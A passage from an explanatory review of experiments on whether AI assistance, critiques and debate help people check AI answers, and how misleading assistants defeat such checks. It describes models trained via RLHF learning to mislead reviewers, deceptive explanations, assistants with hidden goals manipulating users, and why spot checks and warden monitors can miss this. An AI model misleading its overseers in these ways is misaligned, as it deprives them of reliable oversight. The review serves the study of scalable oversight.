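| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, payment and feedback | 16.8 | 18.7 | 53% |

Payment and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but they also raised the break-even accuracy from 31 to 53 percent. People who were paid and given feedback solved many more puzzles on their own, so they had less to gain from the AI and more to lose, like the practiced raters in Google DeepMind's experiment.

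People would probably treat a better AI differently from a worse one, though these limits assume they wouldn't. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw ten right suggestions before the first wrong one, and people who have used a reliable AI for months have seen many more. As an AI improves, it makes fewer errors, but people may be more likely to accept each one.

Whether wrong advice can help also depends on the kind of question. A wrong number can offset a person's own error or give them a sense of scale, as seems to have happened in Schoenegger's forecasting experiment. A wrong answer about the color of a uniform can do neither, so it could help only if it prompted people to think again or came with useful evidence. The film experiments showed no sign of such a benefit large enough to make up for the harm.

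Advice that greatly improves average accuracy can still create a serious problem if some errors are much more harmful than others. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 changes to a program, of which 10 contain a security hole. Alone, she wrongly rejects 50 safe changes and catches 6 of the holes. She then gets advice from an AI that calls every change safe, which makes it 99 percent accurate. With its advice, she wrongly rejects only 10 safe changes but catches only 2 holes. She makes 18 mistakes instead of 54, but four more holes reach users.

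## Whether AI assistants help people check AI answers

An AI that points out possible faults instead of giving a verdict might have helped that reviewer catch the security holes she missed. Researchers have also tested whether people check answers better when they can question an AI about its answer or read arguments for two competing answers.

Their checking adds something only if they do better than they would by accepting whatever the AI said.

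### Critiques

A critique names a possible fault in one part of an answer. Like decomposition, it could help by replacing a large question (does this program work?) with a small one (does this line fail on an empty file?). It is also a form of disagreement, so it may prompt a reviewer to recheck an answer she was about to accept.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Paid reviewers then listed all the faults they could find in summaries of stories and articles. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. These reviewers listed about 50 percent more faults than the others without taking much longer, and most of the faults they listed came from the model's critiques.

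To check whether the longer lists were also better, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a planted fault that was hard to notice. Reviewers found the planted fault 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without. The summaries' writers judged about the same share of complaints valid in both groups (71 and 73 percent). But because the assisted reviewers complained more, they made about 0.4 invalid complaints per summary, compared with 0.2 for unassisted reviewers.

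Further tests suggested that the model could recognize some flawed answers but not explain the flaw. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an answer is sound just because the model's critiques of it are weak.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that they had trained largely on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code. Reviewers working with CriticGPT found its comments already in the review form and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own.

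These teams wrote more complete reviews than people alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working without it. For a given rate of false or trivial complaints, the teams' reviews were more complete than any the models produced alone. Jain and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which the team could not exceed the AI's own performance, which is true of completeness but not of this trade-off. People contributed more by deleting bad comments than by adding good ones.

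This comparison used only programs with known bugs, so it doesn't measure how often a critic leads people to reject sound code. That could matter a lot when most code is sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a critic helps a reviewer catch 25 more of them but also leads her to reject 45 (5 percent) of the sound programs she would otherwise have accepted. She then makes 20 more mistakes overall than she would have without the critic.

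The researchers also tried the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to have found a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second reviewer re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent received a rating that low. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had objected to. Some people may also have accepted false objections.

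McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics might remove some human biases from training data but introduce new, consistent ones. People using the same critic would then share its errors.

Both experiments used models that are now very old. A newer experiment suggests when a critic is useful, although its judges were AI models too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether stronger models had correctly solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one version, the judge saw only the stronger model's answer and its defense of that answer. In another, it also saw a critic's view.

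The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

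Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently, but the same distinction could apply to human reviewers. They can benefit from a critic that is often wrong if they run the program to see whether a reported bug is real. If they leave the critic's comments in place instead, they repeat its errors.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In a conversation, people can choose what help to ask for. They can ask for a missing fact, break the question into parts, or ask the same thing twice to see whether the answer changes.

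*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether AI assistants help people check AI answers, using a method called sandwiching at Anthropic. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers check their answers against the experts'.

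One group answered four-option multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Another had five minutes to answer a four-option question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it all. Participants could discuss each question with a chatbot they knew was unreliable, but could not search the web.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
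|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model showed clear complementary performance, doing about 10 percentage points better than the model alone with the best prompting and much better than people without it.

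Participants said they came to trust the assistant's facts on the exam questions, but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some reported asking about each option separately and clearing the conversation in between, so that the model would not repeat an earlier mistake. For the stories, they asked for quotes that they could find in the text. These methods resemble decomposition and presenting evidence without a verdict.

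The experiment was small, with 100 questions for each condition and five people for each task. The researchers also left out the top scorer in each group (84 percent on the exams and 89 percent on the stories, both without help) because they reasoned that these two already had the knowledge or skill the model was supposed to supply. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which overseers usually can't do.

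The model made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. When the exam group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

People could get a similar result without judging the model's answers, by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the others. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggest in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that this explains part of the gain on the exam questions.

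They re-analyzed the conversations and found that longer ones were less successful. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second set of data from Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful cross-examination had produced the gain, longer conversations might have been more successful. But this evidence is weak, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. On the story questions, conversation length made no difference.

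A rough calculation makes the explanation more convincing. Someone who scores 57.2 percent on questions with four options might know 42.9 percent of the answers and guess the rest at random. If she instead copies the model on the questions she doesn't know, and it is right on 57.2 percent of those, her score rises to

42.9 + 57.1 × 0.572 = 75.6 percent

The participants scored 75.4 percent. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72.0 percent, but they scored 76.8 percent. They may have gained something extra on the stories, perhaps because they could check the model's quotes against the text.

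The calculation favors the simple strategy because it assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer correctly, and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the others. Still, it shows that people could have beaten the model by a wide margin without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Questions outside people's knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that most participants couldn't answer alone. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, discussed the question with an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave a final answer. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants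 knew that it was usually but not always right.

Everyone received instructions on the methods that Bowman's participants had found useful. Before the conversation, half also read two arguments by the model, one for each option, meant to make them consider the opposite.

The discussion raised people's accuracy from about 55 percent to 71 percent, but they could have scored 75 percent by copying the model's direct answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved.

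Reading both arguments did help people on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. It also made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, those who had read both arguments roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, while the others multiplied theirs by five. Since the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, even a large benefit on those would have had a small effect on the overall result. If they accounted for the whole difference between 73 and 69 percent, the gain on them would be 16 percentage points.

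People found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. Together with the overall score, this implies that they were right about 82 percent of the time when the model's direct answer was right. Compared with copying the model's answers, they gained about 9 percentage points of accuracy by correcting wrong answers and lost about 13 by rejecting right ones.

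Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself, or combined useful facts from several replies. The rest were mostly luck or mistakes in entering an answer. So some people got more out of the model than its first answer, even on unfamiliar subjects. However, looking for contradictions won't help people catch a wrong answer if the assistant is consistent.

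### Twenty minutes of research

People in Study 1 spent about seven minutes on a question and couldn't check facts elsewhere. In Study 2, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, along with its explanation. They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without using AI.

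Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. One question was which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." According to GPT-4's answer, one sentence used the word for crying and the other the word for screaming, and the list included both words. This is a form of decomposition, because it breaks the question into parts that participants can check in a dictionary.

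The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73 percent of the time and people without them 74 percent, and neither group did better than copying GPT-4. In the first wave of participants, the group with lists did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, when people earned an extra $15 for each right answer, there was no difference. The quality of the lists may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to lead to useful research.

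Participants reported their confidence in GPT-4's answer after reading it and again after their research. The research made them more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A wrong legal analysis may describe the statute and the relevant cases correctly but misapply them, so someone who checks those descriptions will find no mistakes.

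The research had some benefit, because people moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right between their first impression and their final judgment. But they didn't recognize enough of its mistakes to make up for the right answers they rejected.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied far more. Two got about 90 percent right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others got less than 60 percent. The researchers did not assign these ten at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

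The AI's answer may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest. It probably also led people to make the same errors. Scores in the group without lists had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the ten people without AI. We would expect this if most people in the first group usually followed GPT-4.

### Arguments for both sides

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems could debate a question while a person judged who was right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that even a judge with little expertise could find the truth. Like other advice, a debate could help by leading the judge to consider the opposite view, supplying evidence, and pointing out which part of an argument is in dispute.

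The first experiments with human judges found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right answer and a wrong answer to questions about long stories. The judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. Some also saw short quotes the writers had selected, and others saw the quotes and the arguments. Judges did best with the quotes alone. Fact-checkers in a later Google DeepMind study also did best with evidence alone.

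The researchers thought the arguments might have failed because neither side had replied to the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counterarguments and used more capable judges, who had up to five minutes and could decline to answer. With quotes alone, the judges were right 75 percent of the time and wrong 17 percent. With arguments and counterarguments added, they were right 72 percent of the time and wrong 21 percent. The difference was not significant, and it disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to decline if unsure.

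Two later experiments used questions from the same collection but did not let the judges read the stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), most debaters were members of New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story and show the judge short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. The judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. In the comparison group, judges talked to a single adviser, called a consultant, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

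*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with AI debaters. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time.

| Experiment | Could judges read the story? | Accuracy with both sides | Accuracy in the comparison group |
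|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, two rounds, human writers | Yes, for a few minutes | 72% | 75% (quotes alone) |
| 2023, human debaters | No | 84% | 74% (one consultant) |
| 2024, AI debaters | No | 88% | 78% (one consultant) |

(Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a debater and found no difference between debate and a single consultant. They suspected that it was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they had not given it good enough instructions.)

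The results differ partly because the judges had different access to the story. In the later experiments, judges learned about the story only from the debaters, so the debate supplied evidence as well as arguments. In the earlier ones, judges could look at the story themselves, and the comparison group already had both sides' quotes. The arguments added nothing to the quotes in those experiments, so much of the benefit of the later debates may have come from the evidence.

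Hidden evidence can't fully explain every debate result, because Elasky's AI judges could see the entire problem and the proposed answer. But in those tests a single critique did as well as a longer debate, which leaves little evidence that the back-and-forth itself helps.

The comparison groups also differed. A judge whose only adviser argues for the wrong answer may never see the passage that would expose the error. Michael and colleagues attribute 52 percent of the mistakes with human consultants to the consultant hiding or obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage, but sometimes fails to find it. In human debates, 46 percent of the mistakes happened after the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate too early.

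### Gains beyond accepting the AI's answer

In both debate experiments, a judge who always accepted a single consultant's answer would have been right exactly half the time. Judges who talked to a consultant scored 74 and 78 percent, so they could often tell when the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer. They couldn't rely on their own knowledge, because the stories were fictional and hidden from them. These are some of the best results for human judges who know less than the AI they are checking.

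But most assistants are right far more than half the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right 92.5 percent of the time on similar questions when it could read the stories and choose an answer. By that measure, Khan's judges, who scored 88 percent with debate, would have done better to accept the model's answer. Debate therefore looks most useful when the overseer has a specific reason not to trust the AI's own choice. Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment in which debate or a similar method helped human judges outperform people who saw only a modern model's preferred answer and its argument for it.

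Bowman's participants did score higher than they would have by accepting the model's answers, but probably largely because they already knew many answers that it didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve. A person who knows 42.9 percent of the answers and copies the rest from a model that is right 57.2 percent of the time scores 18 percentage points higher than the model. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, she scores only 2 points higher, even if she never wrongly overrules it and its mistakes are as common on the questions she knows as on the others.

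The contractors who worked with CriticGPT contributed in a different way, by removing false complaints. They could do this without having found the bugs themselves, but they still needed to understand the code or be able to run it. It is harder to say how much Saunders's reviewers added, because the experiment did not compare their lists of faults with the model's own critiques.

Being able to check a claim can therefore remain useful after an AI knows more than its overseer, but Study 2 shows how easily people fail to use that ability. Its participants had 20 minutes and could use the internet, and those in the second wave were offered a bonus for being right. However, they started with the AI's answer and mostly became more confident in it. Khan's judges had much less to read, but half of it came from a debater whose task was to prove the other debater wrong.

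## Whether the gains survive a subtly misleading assistant

A debate gives the judge an opponent whose job is to expose misleading arguments. Most people who ask an AI for help have no such opponent. The experiments on flawed advice might seem to show that they don't need one:

1. People have judged better with help from flawed assistants.
2. A misleading assistant is a flawed assistant.
3. So people will judge better with help from a misleading assistant.

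Experiments support the claim that flawed AI advice can improve human judgment, but they cover only some kinds of flaw. They therefore don't establish that subtly misleading advice, which is flawed by definition, would also help.

The bad assistant in Schoenegger's forecasting experiment, which posed as a superforecaster, is weak evidence that the gains would survive an assistant designed to mislead. Its errors weren't designed to match the mistakes its users were likely to make, and on the bitcoin question its exaggeration happened to offset theirs. A misleading assistant would tend to make the mistakes its users would make themselves.

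### Noise, bias, selected errors and persuasion

The argument works best for noisy advice, which usually helps people who give it modest weight. The effect of biased advice is less predictable. An assistant that overstates every risk will help a reviewer who understates risks and harm one who already overstates them.

An assistant can also be right about most things and consistently wrong about one. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had 169 psychology students classify made-up tissue samples as healthy or diseased, depending on which of two colors was more common. Half of the students saw suggestions from a simulated AI, which was right on 50 of the 60 samples. It was wrong on the other 10, which all had the same mix of colors. Students without the AI misclassified an average of 0.7 of those 10, and students with it misclassified 2.2.

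The students still rejected most of the wrong suggestions, but anyone who looked at the sample could easily see these errors. The students also did the task well on their own, so the AI could do little to help them on the other 50.

Persuasion makes wrong answers harder to reject. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for right answers to ten two-option questions. A partner in a live chat tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or a person who earned money for persuading them. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and some different questions.

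| Quiz takers' accuracy | Paid human partner | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner | 70.2% | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| Partner argued for the right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Partner argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Break-even | 50% | 55% | 68% |

The last row shows how often the partner would have to argue for the right answer before people did as well as they did alone. Claude helped more than the human partners when it argued for the right answer and did more harm when it argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", which may explain part of its advantage.

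An assistant as persuasive as Claude that misled people on one question in ten would still raise their average accuracy by about 9 percentage points. But on the questions where it misled them, their accuracy would fall from 70 percent to about 55 percent, and an overseer's job is to find those errors.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

Organizations often average several people's judgments so that individual errors cancel. A shared assistant can undermine this even while it makes each person more accurate.

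Suppose 25 overseers each estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent, unbiased and typically about 10. Averaging the 25 estimates divides the typical error by the square root of 25, reducing it to 2. Now suppose they all use an assistant whose estimate is always 20 too high, and each overseer gives that estimate a weight of 0.3.

Each overseer keeps 70 percent of her own error, or 7, and takes on 30 percent of the assistant's, or 6. Her combined error is √(7² + 6²), or 9.2, which is lower than the 10 she started with. Averaging the panel's estimates shrinks the first part from 7 to 1.4 but leaves the second at 6, because all the overseers take on the same error from the assistant. The panel's error is therefore √(1.4² + 6²), or 6.2.

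| | Typical error of one overseer | Typical error of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 2 |
| Separate assistants with independent errors of the same size | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| One shared assistant | 9.2 | 6.2 |

If the organization tested overseers one at a time, it would conclude that the shared assistant helps. But even a panel of two would do slightly worse with the assistant than without it (7.8 compared with 7.1). A panel of 25 would benefit only if every member weighted the advice below 2 percent.

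The assistant doesn't have to err in the same direction every time to mislead the panel. If it were 20 too high on one question and 20 too low on the next, the panel's error on each question would still be 6.2, because all 25 people would have seen the same wrong number. The assistant's errors would cancel within the panel only if its members saw different ones.

In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with 600 people in groups of four. Over 25 rounds, participants estimated a room's temperature on an unfamiliar scale. They saw a thermometer and the other members' previous estimates. The thermometer was always right, although participants had heard it might not be. In some groups, the researchers distorted each estimate before posting it, so everyone saw the same wrong number. In others, they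 distorted it separately for each viewer, by amounts drawn from the same range.

On average, 7.5 percent of people in groups with shared distortions were close to the rest of their group but far from the true temperature, compared with 2.9 percent in groups with separate distortions. People gave their peers' estimates about the same weight in both conditions, so the difference seems to come from the distortions being shared. The experiment is weaker evidence that shared distortion is worse than none, because the figure for groups without distortion was 4.1 percent and their average accuracy did not differ reliably from that of either distorted condition.

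*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that people's choices became more alike after they consulted an AI, even though its tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear pushed their choices apart.

The panel example also assumes that overseers' own errors are independent, which they often aren't. If all 25 overseers were 20 too low on average, on top of their individual errors, the same assistant would reduce the panel's error from 20.1 to 8.1. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found something like this in cancer diagnosis. Without AI, people made so many of the same mistakes that majority voting raised accuracy only from 67.8 to 70.5 percent, whereas independent errors would have allowed 75.6 percent. AI help during the task nearly halved a measure of their shared errors, and voting then helped more. A shared assistant can thus improve a panel if it doesn't share the panel's misconceptions.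 A misleading assistant is unlikely to help in the cases that matter, because its errors fall where people are prone to believe them.

### Rare but serious flaws

Average accuracy is also a poor guide when most of the work is sound. In an invented example, an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are seriously flawed. Alone, she catches 60 percent of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 20 percent of the sound ones. With an assistant, she catches 30 percent and wrongly rejects 5 percent.

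| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs caught | 30 | 15 |
| Flawed outputs missed | 20 | 35 |
| Sound outputs wrongly rejected | 190 | 48 |
| Correct judgments | 79% | 92% |

Almost everything a manager is likely to measure has improved. The overseer makes far fewer mistakes, and 24 percent of her rejections are correct, up from 14 percent. But she misses 15 additional serious flaws. If missing a flaw is more than about 9.5 times as bad as rejecting a sound output, the assistant has made the review worse.

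This can happen without any clever deception. The overseer's ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones, measured by d′, is about 1.1 with or without the assistant. She has only become more lenient, as she might after weeks of hearing that almost everything is fine. She could catch as many flaws as before by becoming stricter again, though she would also raise more false alarms. An assistant that made flawed outputs look sound would do more lasting damage, because being stricter would no longer help her as much.

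### How wrong answers become convincing

An assistant can become misleading without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This can reward answers that sound right even when they are wrong.

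*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that are long outdated. One answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. Paid reviewers judged whether each output was correct. They had three minutes to check an answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten to check a program, which they could run.

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but reviewers approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Reviewers accepted 41 to 47 percent of wrong answers to the passage questions before training and 65 to 70 percent afterward. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 30 to 48 percent. Reviewers spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so less effort doesn't explain the increase. The wrong answers now came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented,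 and the wrong programs were harder to read.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in how the models had been trained. The software had cut the passages so short that, in about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model answering the questions couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that scored the answers was never given the passage. The first model could therefore still earn a good score by being persuasive, though rarely by being right.

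Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three setups and used a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no sign of the model gaining approval at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human reviewers or retrain the programming model. They also accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say that this has happened in real products.

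The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does, but its results with human reviewers still matter, because reviewers who could see the passage accepted most of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to be persuasive. The faulty training also resembles a real problem. An overseer who can't check an answer is in much the same position as a scoring model that isn't given the passage, so her approval will depend heavily on how the answer sounds.

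Explanations can make an AI's wrong answers more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI's verdict. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people's belief in it rose by about 0.7 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.3. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, belief fell by about 1.7 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.7.

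Deceptive explanations for headlines also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people already leaned toward the truth, which left honest explanations less to change. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when the stated facts didn't support the conclusion.

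The trivia results need more caution because one example in the paper is mislabeled. It treats the claim that an airplane's black box is black as true, and labels a correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

### What a misleading source does to each benefit

Averaging the overseer's estimate with the assistant's still improves her judgment on ordinary cases, where the assistant is right or its errors differ from hers. When the assistant misleads, averaging makes her estimate worse, because the assistant's number either increases her error or pulls her away from an estimate that was nearly right.

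The benefit of anchoring partly survives, because a misleading assistant has to give numbers on roughly the right scale to be believable. Those numbers will keep a complete novice from giving an absurd answer. An overseer who already knows the scale gains nothing from them, and a plausible wrong number makes her less accurate.

A misleading assistant can eliminate the benefit of reflection, because an overseer has no reason to think again when the assistant agrees with her mistake. It can also keep her from admitting that she is unsure, as in the film experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The benefit holds up better when reflection doesn't depend on which answer the assistant chooses, as with the arguments for both options that Recchia and colleagues tested.

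Whether decomposition still helps depends on who chooses the parts. If an overseer divides a contract into obligations and checks each one against the law herself, a misleading assistant can do little to distort her judgment. But if the assistant supplies the list, it can leave out the clause that matters, and the experiments with car-repair diagrams suggest that she won't notice it is missing. The same problem arises when an assistant presents evidence without a verdict, because it can leave out the evidence that matters.

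A biased assistant can make people's judgment worse, even after they stop using it. In a second experiment by Vicente and Matute, people classified 60 samples with the biased AI and then 25 more without it, and they kept making its characteristic mistake. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found across experiments with 1,401 people that interacting with a biased AI strengthened people's biases more than interacting with other people did, often without their noticing. An assistant that is usually right also teaches people useful things, so an overseer may come away with better judgment in general but a new blind spot.

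### Trust, spot checks and independent judgments

One reply is that people will stop trusting an assistant that isn't useful. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this. Over the ten questions, people became less willing to follow the AI when it argued for a wrong answer, but not significantly less willing when it argued for a right one. After someone confidently saw through one of Claude's wrong arguments, the success rate of its arguments fell from 73 to 61 percent. DeepSeek's success rate also fell in this situation, but that of human partners did not.

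But those partners argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people many chances to catch them. An assistant has to be useful, which limits how often it can be wrong but not which cases it gets wrong. The assistant in the rare-flaw example raises accuracy from 79 to 92 percent, so its users have good reason to trust it more. Vicente and Matute found that the students who followed the AI's errors most also rated it as more helpful and more accurate. This reply therefore supports the claim that people will keep gaining on ordinary cases, but it gives little assurance about the rest.

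Spot checks can expose a misleading assistant only if the person checking isn't misled too. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who look over a few examples have the same human limits as the reviewers. A useful check needs a reliable answer from an independent source, such as a laboratory test or a slow review by experts who haven't seen the assistant's opinion.

It also needs many more cases than people might expect. If an organization rechecks 100 random outputs from the rare-flaw example, it will find about five flawed ones. The overseer would miss two of these working alone and three or four with the assistant, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. By a standard formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop in her catch rate, the organization would need her to review about 42 flawed outputs with the assistant and another 42 without it. At 50 flaws per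 1,000 outputs, finding those 84 means determining which of roughly 1,700 outputs are flawed.

Planting outputs with known flaws takes much less effort, since every planted case tests the overseers. This measures how well they catch flaws like the planted ones, which may be easier to notice than the flaws a misleading assistant would hide.

Independent first judgments are a stronger safeguard. If the 25 panel members wrote down their estimates before seeing the assistant's, the average of those first estimates would be off by only 2, whatever the assistant said. The organization could also compare the first and final averages. A shift of about 6 would show how strongly the assistant had influenced the panel, but not whether it had moved the panel away from the truth or corrected a shared mistake.

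For yes-or-no questions, the tiebreaker procedure in *Beyond AI advice* hides the AI's answer from everyone, so the AI can't sway anyone with a persuasive explanation. But the procedure needs people who can judge the question unaided. If no reviewer understands a proof, an independent first judgment of it is little more than a guess. Overseers may also bring errors they learned from the assistant into their first judgments, as people did with the tissue samples.

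### A second AI that warns the user

Overseers could also get help noticing when an assistant is misleading them, and a general warning does some good. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people followed wrong suggestions less often when told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time than when told that it was right 80 percent of the time. A simple message that AI systems can be wrong or biased also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias, but those who read it still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI.

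A more specific approach is to add a second AI, which Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) call a warden in *LLM Wardens*. It reads the messages between a user and an assistant and can privately advise the user after each one, but it can't block or change what the assistant writes. In their experiment, 120 people each made four decisions while talking to an AI assistant. They chose a job candidate, an investment and a business strategy, and decided how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. In two of these conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a poor investment with a high fee.

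People did what the misleading assistant wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one, even though the warden was an older and weaker Google model than the assistant it was watching. In simulations with AI models in the user's place, weak wardens reduced the misleading assistant's success rate from 34.7 to 13.5 percent, nearly as low as the 10.8 percent with wardens as capable as the assistant. This suggests that a warden may be able to recognize manipulation even when it is less capable than the assistant doing it.

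The warden was least effective in the hiring decision, where the reduction of 19 percentage points was not significant. Manipulation is harder to recognize in hiring because honest advisers also emphasize one candidate's strengths and another's weaknesses. The experiment had no group that decided without an assistant, so it isn't clear whether people with both a misleading assistant and a warden did better or worse than they would have alone. Some people would presumably have chosen the poor option anyway.

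The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success fell by 8.6 points. If being manipulated and wrongly resisting good advice are equally bad, a warden is worth having only when at least a fifth of conversations involve a misleading assistant. If only one in 100 does, being manipulated has to be about 24 times as bad for the warden to be worth having. This calculation probably overstates the warden's harm, because some of the resistance was sensible. In the file decision, for example, people often offered the honest assistant the specific files it needed instead of a whole folder.

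A larger uncertainty is whether wardens would notice an assistant that misleads without promoting a particular choice. The assistants in this experiment were instructed to steer people toward one, and that can show in how they argue. A model that learned during training to sound right may show no such signs. Wen and colleagues found that a method for detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on their own models. Faults in how those models were trained make it hard to say how far this result applies elsewhere.

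A warden built like the assistant may share its mistakes, and then the lack of a warning would be falsely reassuring. Agreement among several advisers can be falsely reassuring for the same reason. If three advisers are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and make errors independently, all three will be wrong on only one question in 1,000. If they always make the same errors, all three will be wrong on one in 10, but the overseer will see the same complete agreement as when the errors are independent.

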